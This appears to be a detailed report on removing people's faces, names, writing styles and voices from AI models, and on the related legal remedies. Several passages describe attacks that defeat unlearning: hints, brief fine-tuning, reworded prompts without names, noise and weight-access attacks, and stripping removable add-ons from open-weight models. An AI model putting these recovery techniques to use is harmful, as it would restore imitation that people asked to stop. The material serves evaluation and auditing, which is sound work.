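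They then tried to bring the names back in three ways. The first was to give a vague hint before the question, which for Ferguson was that he is a veteran football coach known for leading competitive teams. The second was to train the model further on part of the forget set, with the names that the original model had given. The third was to train it further on unrelated pictures. The table gives results for the hint and for training on 1% of the forget set, for eight of the fourteen models they compared, with percentages rounded.

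| Method | Forgotten men not named | Other men named correctly | Forgotten men not named, with a hint | Forgotten men not named, after training on 1% of the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 23% | 81% | 10% | – |
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| NPO | 100% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| RMU | 54% | 41% | 21% | 22% |
| RAZOR | 94% | 40% | 85% | 22% |
| SLUG | 96% | 21% | 67% | 13% |
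| MMUnlearner | 100% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| HFRU | 100% | 99% | 100% | 84% |

Gradient ascent and NPO get perfect or nearly perfect scores in three of the four columns, but the models they produced could no longer name Cumberbatch or almost anyone else. An auditor who tested only the three forgotten men would have rated these two methods among the best.

RMU, RAZOR and SLUG left behind knowledge that was easy to recover. Given a hint, the RMU model named the forgotten men in 79% of photographs, compared with 90% for the original model given the same hint. Training the SLUG model on 1% of the forget set, about a dozen photographs, cut its failure rate from 96% to 13%. Part of this recovery could be new learning, because the photographs came with the right names. A tester could check by training a model that had never been trained on the men with the same photographs and comparing how quickly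 the two models learned. If the unlearned model learned much faster, some of the old knowledge had survived.

In Lin and colleagues' experiment, even training on 1,000 unrelated pictures did not bring the names back. It mostly made the models worse at recognising the men they were supposed to remember. Bogen and colleagues cite a different case, in which unrelated text revived a language model's answers about biohazards.

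MMUnlearner and HFRU did much better. MMUnlearner changes only the weights that matter more for recognising the target than for other knowledge. HFRU retrains the part of the model that processes pictures, first with wrong names and then with rewards for sensible descriptions that don't identify the man. The group that developed HFRU also chose the testing method, so someone else needs to confirm HFRU's lead. Still, the result suggests that a developer can remove one person's name from a model without losing everyone else's.

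The wording of the question also mattered. SLUG's model failed to name the forgotten men in 96% of photographs, but when the question contained the right name ("Is the person in the image George Osborne?"), it answered yes 89% of the time. This may exaggerate how much the model retained, because the questions apparently always offered the right name, and a model that said yes to everything would also have scored highly. HFRU's model usually didn't answer yes at first, but after training on the dozen photographs it did so 61% of the time. The researchers also asked each question only once per photograph, and repeated attempts might have revealed more.

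Qwen2.5-VL can't generate images, so none of this is imitation. A chatbot that identifies George Osborne in a photograph gives the user a fact about him. An order to stop imitating Osborne would normally allow that, although an erasure request under data protection law might not.

### Steering an image model away from a person

At each step in removing noise from a picture, an image generator uses a network to predict what the noise is, given the prompt. In 2023 Gandikota and colleagues introduced ESD, a method that retrains the network to move away from whatever a particular name adds to the picture. The network learns to make this prediction whenever the prompt contains the name:

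$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_0(x_t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_0(x_t,c)-\epsilon_0(x_t)\big]$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is the prediction of a frozen copy of the original network, $x_t$ is the half-finished picture, $c$ is the name, and $\eta$ sets the strength. The bracket is the change in the prediction when the name is added. Suppose the original network predicts (2, 1) without a prompt and (3, 3) for "Henry Cavill", a change of (1, 2). With $\eta$ = 1, the target is (2, 1) − (1, 2) = (1, −1). Given the name, a network that matches this target moves the picture away from Cavill's face by as much as the original network moved it towards his face.

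Other methods replace the person instead of steering away from them. They train the network to predict for "Henry Cavill" what the original network would have predicted for a neutral phrase such as "a man". Many also train it to keep its predictions for other prompts unchanged. UCE applies the same idea to the weights that connect words to parts of the picture, and finds the new weights with a single calculation.

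In *Unlearn in Context*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested five such methods on real people. They made Stable Diffusion unlearn ten celebrities at once, including Cavill, Margot Robbie and Elon Musk, and generated 2,000 pictures with prompts at eight levels. The simplest prompt was just the name. Others added an action, companions or a detailed scene, or asked for a close-up, half-length or full-length portrait. A vision-language model compared each picture with a reference photograph and scored the resemblance from 0 to 4, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale of 0 to 100. They scored pictures of 15 other celebrities the same way, and repeated the experiment with Cavill as the only target.

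| Method | Resemblance to the ten erased celebrities | Resemblance to 15 others, after erasing ten | Resemblance to 15 others, after erasing only Cavill |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.5 | 31.4 | 89.0 |
| ESD | 11.8 | 31.7 | 80.0 |
| AP | 13.6 | 15.0 | 84.4 |
| AGE | 18.8 | 7.0 | 73.5 |
| ACE | 29.5 | 76.7 | 74.2 |

Erasing one celebrity did limited harm to the others, but erasing ten did a great deal of harm with every method except ACE, which was also the least effective at erasing. With AGE, the 15 people who were not targets came out less recognisable than the ten who were. These methods would therefore be a serious problem for a developer that has to obey hundreds of separate orders. A face filter has a similar problem when its list grows.

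The first column gives average scores, which don't show how many of the pictures people would recognise as the celebrity. ESD's average of 11.8 could mean that about 12% of its pictures were perfect likenesses and the rest showed strangers, which would be a clear failure to comply. It could also mean that nearly half scored 1 out of 4, which the instructions describe as a weak match, such as someone of the same sex or age group. That probably wouldn't be one, so a court would need the distribution of the scores as well as the average.

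Pham and colleagues propose training with more varied prompts. Photographs of Barack Obama often include a suit and an American flag, so a method that erases everything associated with his name may also make the model worse at drawing suits and flags. They therefore pair each prompt with one that differs only in the person, such as "Henry Cavill waving" and a neutral phrase for a man waving. This reduced ESD's score for the erased celebrities from 11.8 to 5.5 and raised its score for the others from 31.7 to 46.2. It improved erasure with all five methods, though UCE and ACE became slightly worse at drawing the other celebrities by this measure.

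The example prompts for the celebrities all contain the person's name. The researchers tried prompts without a name only for Mario, whom He and colleagues had also produced from descriptions. ESD's pictures scored 0.8 for resemblance when prompts named Mario and gave him an action, but 48.5 when prompts described him without the name. UCE's score rose from 1.3 to 77.3 in the same comparison. In these tests, unlearning did little more than stop the model from producing Mario when the prompt named him. More varied training made both methods worse on the descriptions, raising the scores to 59.1 for ESD and 84.6 for UCE, presumably because the training prompts still relied on the name.

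ACE is the exception. It scored only 1.4 without the name, so it must have removed or blocked much more than the link between the word "Mario" and the picture. It is uncertain whether ACE could do the same for an actor. Mario is easier to describe than a human face, which makes him easier to bring back but perhaps also easier for ACE to target. ACE was the weakest of the five on the ten celebrities, even when prompts named them.

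Besides rewording prompts, an attacker can disturb the generation process. When Pham and colleagues did this with random noise, the average resemblance for AP's erased celebrities rose to 39.6, nearly three times the score without noise, although they used a smaller set of prompts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back*, attacked models altered by ten unlearning methods. With access to the weights, they recovered the erased content in 73% to 97% of attempts on average, depending on the task. The tasks were nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes, so the rates may be different for a real person's face. Even without an attack, ordinary prompts produced Van Gogh's style 60% of the time, with individual methods ranging from 20% to 98%.

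### Unlearning a face from one photograph

Some generators don't need a person's name because they copy the face from a photograph, which serves as a reference sample. EG3D, for example, is a face generator that can draw the same head from different angles. For EG3D to imitate a particular person, a separate network first converts a photograph into a latent code, a list of numbers that represents the face. EG3D then turns the code back into pictures.

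A method called GUIDE was the first to make such a generator unlearn one identity from a single photograph. It converts the photograph into a code $w_u$ and compares this with $\bar{w}$, the code of the average face. It then chooses a target code on the opposite side of the average:

$$w_t=\bar{w}-d\,\frac{w_u-\bar{w}}{\|w_u-\bar{w}\|}$$

The developer sets $d$, the distance from the average face to the target. Suppose codes had only two numbers, the average face were (1, 1) and the photograph gave (4, 5). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). With $d$ = 10, the target is (1, 1) − 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−5, −7). For example, if the person has an unusually long face, the target would tend to have an unusually short one. The developer trains the generator to draw the target's face whenever it receives the person's code, and to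 keep drawing the same faces as before for other codes.

A second photograph of the same person gives a slightly different code, so GUIDE also trains on codes near the first one. In *LEGATO*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether this covers photographs that the developer never used, using celebrity photographs from outside the generator's training data. They used a face recognition network to compare the faces that the generator produced from each photograph before and after unlearning. A similarity near 0 means the face has changed completely.

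| Method | Similarity on the photograph used for unlearning | Similarity on other photographs of the same person |
|---|---|---|
| GUIDE, one person | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| LEGATO, one person | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| GUIDE, three people | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| LEGATO, three people | −0.02 | 0.20 |

Both methods worked less well on other photographs, so an auditor should never test with the picture the developer used. A similarity of 0.18 is hard to judge without a match threshold for the recognition network. GUIDE's 0.47 after unlearning three people looks more worrying, because the generator had kept much of each face.

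LEGATO uses the same target as GUIDE but puts the change in a small add-on with 1.5 million adjustable numbers, leaving the original 28.2 million frozen. This makes training faster and does less damage to other faces. But someone who has the model's files could probably remove the add-on and recover the original generator. This may not matter much for a service that runs on the company's own computers. For an open-weight model, LEGATO is closer to a removable filter than to unlearning, regardless of its similarity scores.

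*SUGAR* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives each erased person a different substitute face, chosen by a second network, and is designed to preserve the faces of people with similar codes. After the generator had unlearned 50 people, the average similarity between old and new pictures of celebrities it was supposed to keep was 0.35 with SUGAR and 0.13 with GUIDE, where a perfect result would be 1. GUIDE changed the erased faces more thoroughly, but at this scale it also changed nearly everyone else's.

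Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether people could recognize the faces, which matters more for a legal test than the scores do. Sixty participants gave 579 answers, each time trying to pick the picture of the same person from five options. For the erased faces, between 80% and 100% of participants failed to find the match. Guessing would fail 80% of the time, so the pictures gave them little or no help. For the faces the model was supposed to keep, participants found the match 86% of the time with SUGAR and 1.9% with GUIDE. However, the participants were matching strangers' faces, and someone's friends or fans might notice a resemblance that they missed.

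In this study, training without the nearby codes made the generator draw a different person when given the original photograph, but features of the erased person could still appear when it was given other photographs. Including the nearby codes reduced this problem. But real people who look like the target have similar codes, and they suffered the most accidental damage.

The choice of substitute can reveal who asked to be erased. According to Nguyen and colleagues, GUIDE's erased faces form a distinct cluster inside the model, so someone could test a photograph and work out that the person in it had been removed. The blocked names in ChatGPT leaked in a similar way. SUGAR's varied substitutes blend in with ordinary faces, which protects the erased people but leaves an outside auditor with less evidence that the company has erased them.

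These experiments suggest another option for a voice cloner that was never trained on Kenjiro Tsuda's voice. It contains nothing of his to delete, but an engineer can train it to produce someone else's voice whenever it receives his. GUIDE and LEGATO do the same with faces from outside the training data, and researchers have begun to try this with speakers. The developer would need recordings of Tsuda, and a man who happened to sound like him might no longer be able to clone his own voice.

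### Writing style

For prose, the closest evidence comes from copyright research. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models on translated historical Dutch literary works, then used negative preference optimization (NPO) to unlearn them. To measure the result they built PSALM, a set of ten evaluators that each use a language model to compare two texts. Some evaluators cover writing style and narrative voice, others cover characters and plot, and several cover legal exceptions such as parody. The style evaluator splits its work into smaller tasks, one of which is to compare vocabulary, word length and formality while ignoring subject matter.

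Fine-tuning made the models' writing more like the books in every respect that mattered for infringement, including copied wording and abstract features of the storytelling. NPO then reduced the similarity substantially, but PSALM still detected traces of the style.

It is hard to know how much of that remainder came from the books. The models' writing was already somewhat similar to the books before fine-tuning, perhaps because much literary prose shares the same habits, or because the original training data included related texts. The fair comparison is therefore with the model before fine-tuning, since any competent fiction writer may score above zero. An auditor checking whether a model still imitates a newspaper columnist would need a similar baseline, such as the scores of other columnists or of a model that was not trained on her work.

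The experiment was probably easier than complying with a real order would be. The developers knew which texts had produced the style, because they had just added them in a separate round of training. A columnist's articles would be scattered through the original training data, along with quotations, parodies and replies by other people. Scharrenberg and Sun cite a 2025 study by Jia and colleagues in which models passed tests on the material they were meant to forget, but could still reproduce content from texts derived from it, such as fan fiction. They also warn that legal experts have yet to validate PSALM's scores. The scores measure likeness to a book, whereas publicity rights depend on whether people recognise a person.

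### Knowledge and imitation

A developer can make a model forget facts about a person without removing its ability to imitate them, or the reverse. Suppose a chatbot unlearns everything it knew about Sonakshi Sinha's films and family but still follows instructions to speak as her. It would still be impersonating her, and it may harm her more than before because it will probably invent the facts it has lost. A model that could describe her career accurately but could not reproduce her manner of speaking at all would satisfy an order against imitation.

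RWKU, the Dynamic Unlearning Attack and tests in which a model names faces measure only whether a model retains information about a person. The experiments with celebrity pictures and with PSALM measure likeness and style, but not retained information. A high score on a benchmark of facts is therefore almost no evidence that a model has stopped imitating someone.

If a developer fills the forget set with questions and answers about Asha Bhosle's life, the model will learn to withhold her biography. To stop the imitation, the developer could instead fill it with requests to speak or write as Bhosle, paired with the model's own imitations as the answers to avoid, and put her biography in the retain set. NPO's formula would not need to change, since it accepts any prompt and any unwanted answer. The training might still fail on requests that describe her without naming her, as ESD and UCE did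 with Mario, so the forget set should include such requests.

Even a well-chosen forget set may not help much when the user supplies samples of the person's writing. In Gupta and Ishihara's test, three reviews were sometimes enough for Gemini 3 Pro to pass as a particular customer. A model that has unlearned a columnist could probably still imitate her if given three of her articles in the prompt, because it would be using a general skill at matching prose. To prevent this, the developer would have to teach the model to recognise her writing and respond differently, which could also affect other writers with a similar style. An auditor should therefore test a text model both with and without samples of the person's work, and report the results separately.

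## Retraining without the person's data

Exact retraining starts again from random weights. Continuing from the old weights would be cheaper, but those already reflect the target person's data.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons why a training example's effect is hard to undo. Training is incremental, so once a model has seen a photograph, every later update depends slightly on it. The order of the examples is random, and many different sets of weights fit the same data about equally well. The most convincing way to find out what the model would have been without the photograph is to remove it from the data and train the model again from scratch.

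Bourtoule and colleagues build this into their definition of unlearning. Because training is partly random, the definition compares the probabilities of ending up with each possible model:

$$\Pr[U(A(D\cup d),\,d)=M]=\Pr[A(D)=M]\quad\text{for every model } M$$

Here $A$ is the training procedure, $d$ is the person's data, $D$ is all the other data, and $U$ is the unlearning method. The left side describes training with the person's data and then unlearning it, and the right side describes training without it. Exact retraining satisfies the equation because it discards the old model and runs $A(D)$, so researchers judge faster methods by how closely their results match a retrained model.

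For imitation, the standard can be too lenient. Suppose a retrained image model still draws a recognisable Samantha Ruth Prabhu in 5% of attempts. An unlearning method that satisfied the equation would leave the same 5%. A method that steers the model away from her face might lower the rate further, which would violate the equation but comply better with an order to stop imitating her.

### What retraining costs

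In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) cites estimates of about $78 million for training GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reportedly cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. All three are old models, and training a current one could cost quite a different amount.

A company pays for a whole training run whether it leaves out one person's data or many people's, so grouping requests lowers the cost per person. If a run costs $100 million and leaves out 1,000 people's data, the cost is $100,000 per person. If the company was going to train a new model anyway, the main extra expense is finding the data to remove. But someone who complains just after a run may wait many months for the next one, with only a filter to protect her.

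Bourtoule and colleagues designed a form of exact retraining that needs less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). The developer divides the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each, and the models vote on every answer. To remove a photograph, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The developer also trains each model on its shard one slice at a time, saving a checkpoint before adding each slice. If the photograph was in slice 30, the developer goes back to the checkpoint saved before that slice and retrains from there without the photograph.

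The table gives results for 20 shards of 50 slices each, compared with retraining a single model from scratch.

| Task | Deletion requests | Speed-up | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| ImageNet (photographs of many kinds of object) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 percentage points |

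On complex tasks like ImageNet, starting from a model already trained on other data cut the loss to about two points. But complying with an order about a person would require that the earlier model also be free of that person's data.

SISA works best when each request concerns one record, and most people who want an imitation stopped appear in many. If the records fall into $S$ shards at random, the expected number of shards that contain at least one of a person's $n$ records is

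$$S\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{n}\right)$$

For a columnist with 40 articles and a model with 20 shards, this is 20 × (1 − 0.95⁴⁰), or about 17. The company would have to retrain about 17 of its 20 models, which would save very little. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists this problem among SISA's limitations. The company could instead put all her articles in one shard, and Bourtoule and colleagues tested a version that groups the records people are most likely to want deleted. This requires the company to guess who will complain and to know which records are theirs before training.

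The voting also suits classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, but it can't combine portraits from twenty image generators. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) used SISA to produce artificial data by having each model generate samples and then pooling them. A chatbot's developer could perhaps average the models' probabilities for the next word, but each model would have learned from only a twentieth of the text. Researchers were still trying SISA on small image classifiers in 2026, for example in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026).

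According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the guarantee holds when people's removal requests don't depend on the model's output. But someone who demands removal after hearing a model imitate her is reacting to that output. Which people complain may then depend on how the data happened to be divided into shards, and SISA keeps that division when it retrains. The paper proposes choosing each shard independently of the others. For one complaint the effect is probably tiny, but a company should not describe its retraining as mathematically exact without checking whether the guarantee still holds.

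### Whether the ability goes with the data

Retraining without the person's data may not produce a model that is unable to imitate the person, because the two premises behind this approach are often false. The premises are that the original model learned to imitate the person from the person's data, and that the new training run leaves those data out.

To retrain a model without a person's data, the developer must first find those data. Wilf-Townsend notes that tracing every item in a large training set is often infeasible, and that suppliers' descriptions of their datasets can be wrong. A search for Kenjiro Tsuda's name would find his interviews but could miss an episode of *Jujutsu Kaisen* whose caption names only his character. The episode's title wouldn't show whether a copy contains his voice, because he is on the Japanese soundtrack but not the dubbed ones.

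Recognition software can find records without a name, but it makes mistakes at this scale. Suppose a billion training pictures include 10,000 of Prabhu, and a face recogniser misses 1% of them and has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. It would leave about 100 pictures of her in the set and delete about 10,000 of other people, so roughly half of its deletions would be wrong. The pictures it missed would probably be the least useful for learning her face, such as crowd scenes. But the company would still have to test whether the new model had learned her face, because the number of deleted files wouldn't show that.

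The person's data can also return through the output of an older model. Companies sometimes train new models on such output, and Wilf-Townsend cites face-analysis software that learned from artificial pictures made partly by models trained on real pictures. Suppose an old chatbot writes 10 million training texts for its successor, and one in 100,000 is in the columnist's style. The successor will learn from 100 imitations of her, even if the company has deleted every article she wrote. Searching the training set for her published sentences wouldn't find these imitations. An order to retrain should specify whether the company may reuse the old model's output.

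Removing all of a person's own work from the training data still leaves material that others have made about them. Wilf-Townsend suggests that ChatGPT's ability to mimic Shakespeare probably comes partly from the vast commentary on the plays, as well as from the plays themselves. If a developer deleted the plays, the commentary would still quote the famous speeches. Likewise, deleting a columnist's columns would leave the passages her critics quote.

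How much this matters depends on what the model imitates. Articles about Asha Bhosle may contain enough of her opinions, anecdotes and turns of phrase for a chatbot to imitate her persona, but an audio model would have to learn her voice from recordings, possibly an impressionist's. Faces fall in between, because a written description is rarely enough to reproduce one, but fans' drawings might be.

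### Piecing a person together

A model might also infer facts that its training data doesn't include. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave five cities code names and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on their distances and directions from other cities. One training example gave the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 km. City 50337 was Paris, but none of the examples included that fact, and every known city was at least 2,000 km from the hidden one. They trained ten models, each on 25,225 examples (5,045 per hidden city).

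They then asked the models which city and country each code name referred to and what people ate there, without showing them the distances again. The models consistently did better than a baseline that matched the right answers with questions about the wrong cities. In another experiment, models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could say whether a coin was biased. A prose style is more like a coin's bias than a city's identity, because a columnist's preference for short sentences shows only across many quotations. A model could conceivably learn that style from the remaining texts even if no single one made it obvious.

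However, GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to connect the code name to it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that deleting a name from someone's records may not stop a model from linking those records to a person it has already learned about, but much weaker evidence that a model could build a picture of someone new to it. The models also had thousands of clues about each city, far more than other people's articles are likely to contain about a local columnist. The ability was unreliable, and the models failed completely on some mathematical functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them, so current models may well be better still.

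### When the user supplies the person

Removing data from the training set does not stop users from supplying information in their requests. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model from which all knowledge of tigers has been removed. The model still has the concept of a cat, and it retains the concepts "big" and "striped" because it needs them to describe zebras. If a user explains that a tiger is a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers. Removing the concept of stripes as well would make the model worse at describing zebras.

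Shumailov and colleagues argue that the same thing can happen after exact retraining, so developers also need filters. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It also expressly leaves out unlearning for privacy, which is sensible. If a stranger later types some of a woman's data into a prompt, the company has still met her request to erase that data, but it hasn't met a request to stop the imitation.

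Retraining leaves the model's general skill at copying voices or prose intact, so a clip of Tsuda or a few of the columnist's articles may still be enough for it to imitate either person. Restoring the imitation is easier than it is with tigers, because the user can supply a sample instead of a description.

Sometimes the company itself supplies the samples. In July 2026 Meta introduced a feature in its Muse Image generator that let people use photographs from public Instagram profiles as references, and it included those profiles automatically. After a backlash, Meta withdrew the feature within three days (Calabrese, 2026, *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI photo feature after social media backlash*). Retraining the generator without one woman's photographs would not have protected her, because the feature fetched them afresh for each request. Withdrawing the feature did protect her,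 and it took days instead of the months that retraining would have taken.

### Orders to destroy models

Wilf-Townsend traces orders to destroy whole models to a 2019 US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) action against Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested Facebook users' data to target advertisements. The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered the company to delete the data and any algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part" from that data.

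In 2021, the FTC ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to destroy the face recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures after misleading them about it. The company had ninety days to comply, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). A chatbot company given the same deadline would be without a model for about three months if it needed six months to train a replacement.

Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how the remedy has since spread beyond cases about how companies obtained their data. In 2024 the FTC ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models from a face recognition system that had wrongly identified customers as criminals. That complaint was also about what the system did, which makes it closer to a complaint about imitation. But the FTC's 2023 order over children's recordings on Amazon's Alexa let the company keep its existing models and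 restricted only future training. Courts have said little about the limits of the remedy because the FTC usually settles its privacy cases.

The FTC may be losing interest in ordering companies to delete data and algorithms. On 30 March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see such deletion as "more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). According to Law360's version of the report, he also said that all options were still available. The agency has separately set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a generative AI company. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* treats this as a sign of a lighter approach to AI.

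Wilf-Townsend's main objection is that the remedy can be grossly disproportionate. He calls the FTC's wording a "no bad bytes" rule, because a single unlawful blog post among trillions of words would be enough to have a model destroyed. By his calculation, Shakespeare's complete works would make up about 0.000009% of GPT-4's reported training data. On the same basis, forty newspaper articles of 800 words each would make up about 0.0000003%. If the columnist could have the whole model destroyed, she could demand a settlement far larger than the harm she suffered.

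Wilf-Townsend proposes that courts first estimate how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, destroying the model is usually fair. Otherwise, a court should consider how culpable the company was, what each side and the public would lose, and whether a filter, further fine-tuning or unlearning would be enough. Value alone would be a poor test for imitation. Prabhu's photographs add almost nothing to the value of a general image model, but obscene pictures it generates of her could seriously harm her. Under his test, a court may still order destruction if the harm is serious and nothing milder would prevent it.

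A destruction order makes most sense for a small model built around one person, such as a voice model fine-tuned on Tsuda's recordings. Nearly all its value comes from him, and deleting it wouldn't affect other voices. The order would also need to cover the recordings, since the company could otherwise use them to rebuild the model. In a private suit, the company could pay Tsuda not to enforce the order. It would then be using his voice with his permission, so an auditor who found the voice still in use would have to check for a licence before reporting a violation.

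A recent request for deletion concerned much larger models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the maker of Claude for downloading pirated books, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Several class members objected that the settlement should do more, and one asked for the deletion of Anthropic's AI models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California overruled the objections in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (20 July 2026), writing that such requests "go beyond the scope of this Settlement and the remedies attainable thereunder". The court was deciding whether to approve a settlement that didn't include deletion, so the order doesn't establish that a judge could never require it after a trial.

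According to the Authors Guild, Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them, unless the law requires it to preserve them. The company also stated that it had not trained any commercially released language model on any part of the two pirated collections. If that is right, destroying those models would not have removed anything learned from the pirated files. The settlement leaves authors free to sue over what the models produce. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals against the settlement.

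## The remedies compared on voice cloning

Voice cloning is the best case for comparing the remedies because researchers have tested filters and weight changes on the same system. Renaming does not help here, since the user supplies the voice and can leave out the name.

### How three seconds of speech become a voice

Engineers call copying a voice from a short clip zero-shot cloning, because the model needs no training on the person. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) introduced a way to do this that treats speech like text. A program called a codec converts sound into a sequence of codes from a fixed list, and can convert codes back. In the process *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes, the user supplies a short recording, its transcript and a new sentence. The model receives both texts and the recording's codes, then predicts the codes that should come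 next, much as a chatbot continues a paragraph. The most likely continuation is the new sentence in the same voice, which the codec turns into sound.

The model needs very little information about the speaker. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a codec that produces 15 frames a second with ten codes in each, so a three-second clip becomes 3 × 15 × 10 = 450 codes.

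A second way is to compress the clip into a speaker embedding, which in ZONOS3-Mini is only 192 numbers. Qwen3-TTS offers both methods. According to *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), an embedding allows real-time cloning, while the recording and transcript better preserve the speaker's rhythm and intonation. A company that deleted its recordings of Tsuda but kept his embedding could still clone his voice, so an order to delete the recordings should cover the embedding too.

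Anyone can download the weights of Qwen3-TTS and ZONOS3-Mini, and ZONOS3-Mini runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. In a test across 55 sets of recordings, ZONOS3-Mini's clones scored 81.2 out of 100 for similarity to the speaker, while genuine recordings of the same people scored 73.8. This is probably because a clone copies one clip closely, while people sound different from one recording to another. The developers also rewarded the model during training for high scores from the network they later used to test it, though it had already scored 79.8 before that stage. An auditor therefore can't assume that a clone will score lower than a genuine recording.

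### Answering with a random voice

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) confirmed by experiment in *Do Not Mimic My Voice* that exact retraining does not stop zero-shot cloning. They trained VoiceBox, a cloning model, from scratch without the recordings of ten speakers. When they gave it clips of those speakers, its output resembled them almost as closely as before.

Their alternative, Teacher-Guided Unlearning, relies on VoiceBox's ability to generate a new voice when it is given text without a recording. The voice depends on the random noise from which generation starts, so it differs each time. For each training example, a frozen copy of the original model generates a sentence in one of these random voices. The model being changed is given the same sentence and a clip of the target person, and training moves its output towards the random voice. The model also continues to be trained to clone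 other speakers.

The randomness matters because a user could undo a fixed change. If the model always raised Tsuda's pitch by 30%, a voice at 100 hertz would come out at 130, and dividing by 1.3 would restore it. Replacing his voice with the same stranger's every time would be harder to reverse, but it could reveal his request, as GUIDE's substitute faces could.

The table compares some of the methods. Similarity is the cosine similarity between the clip and the output, and the word error rate is the share of words that speech recognition software transcribes wrongly.

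| Model | Similarity to the ten erased speakers | Similarity to other speakers | Word errors with the erased speakers' clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Exact retraining | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% |
| Teacher-Guided Unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

On the same scale, genuine recordings of different people had an average similarity of 0.09, and the middle half of the scores ran from 0.02 to 0.17. An output that scores 0.169 is therefore about as similar to the target's voice as many strangers' voices are.

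Ratings by 25 listeners agreed with the software's scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, the listeners rated the original model's clones of the erased speakers 4.44 for similarity and the unlearned model's output 1.28. They rated second genuine recordings of those speakers only 3.89, so people, like software, can rate a clone as more similar to a clip than another recording of the real person.

The method also worked on a speaker who was not in VoiceBox's training data, reducing similarity from 0.678 to 0.186. It had little effect on the cloning of voices somewhat like an erased speaker's. For clips that scored above 0.40 against an erased speaker's, the similarity between clip and output fell only from 0.637 to 0.622. But real recordings of the same person average 0.66 against each other, so a voice that scores 0.40 is not a very close match, and the result may not hold for a man whom fans would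 mistake for Tsuda.

Kim and colleagues also tried to restore the erased voices by training the unlearned model on recordings of those speakers. With 15 minutes of audio per speaker, similarity rose to 0.735, slightly above the original model's score. The model became bad at cloning everyone else, so Kim and colleagues argue that this amounts to building a new voice model, not recovering the old one. That distinction matters little to Tsuda, because the voice would be back either way, and Tsuda's performances provide far more than 15 minutes of audio. With one minute per speaker, the attempt failed, with a similarity of 0.162, but the training had also damaged the model's cloning of other people. Mixing in other speakers' recordings to prevent that damage might have worked better.

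### When the next person asks

Those ten speakers were erased together, but real requests arrive one at a time. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, applied Teacher-Guided Unlearning to one speaker after another, without keeping the earlier speakers' recordings. The first speaker's similarity fell from 0.721 to 0.164 after the first request, then rose to 0.612 after the second.

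This happens because the method also trains the model on other speakers to protect its general skill. By the second request, the first speaker is no longer in the forget set, so this training restores the model's ability to clone his voice too. A company could put everyone who has asked to be removed in the forget set each time, but it would then have to keep recordings it had been asked to erase. Neither study tested it, but the finding also suggests that someone with the weights might get the model to clone Tsuda's voice again by training it on ordinary recordings of other people, then giving it a three-second clip of him.

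Their solution, CORTIS, limits each update to the 30% of weights that matter most for the new speaker and least for earlier ones and for general cloning. It then removes any part of the update that lies in a direction used for an earlier speaker:

$$\delta_{\text{new}}=\delta-UU^{\top}\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the proposed change to the weights, and the columns of $U$ are the earlier directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Suppose a model had two weights and the first request had used the direction (1, 0). If the proposed change for the second request were (3, 4), CORTIS would apply only (0, 4).

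After five requests, all five speakers had similarity scores below 0.18. The researchers had set the limit for successful forgetting at 0.32, the top of the normal range for different people. Similarity for speakers the model was supposed to keep fell from 0.649 to 0.527, still above the researchers' minimum of 0.46 but a noticeable loss after only five requests. The five voices were also quite different from one another, so similar voices, such as those of two brothers, might be harder to erase in turn. CORTIS discards the recordings but keeps information derived from them about which weights and directions mattered for each person, and a regulator might ask whether that is personal data.

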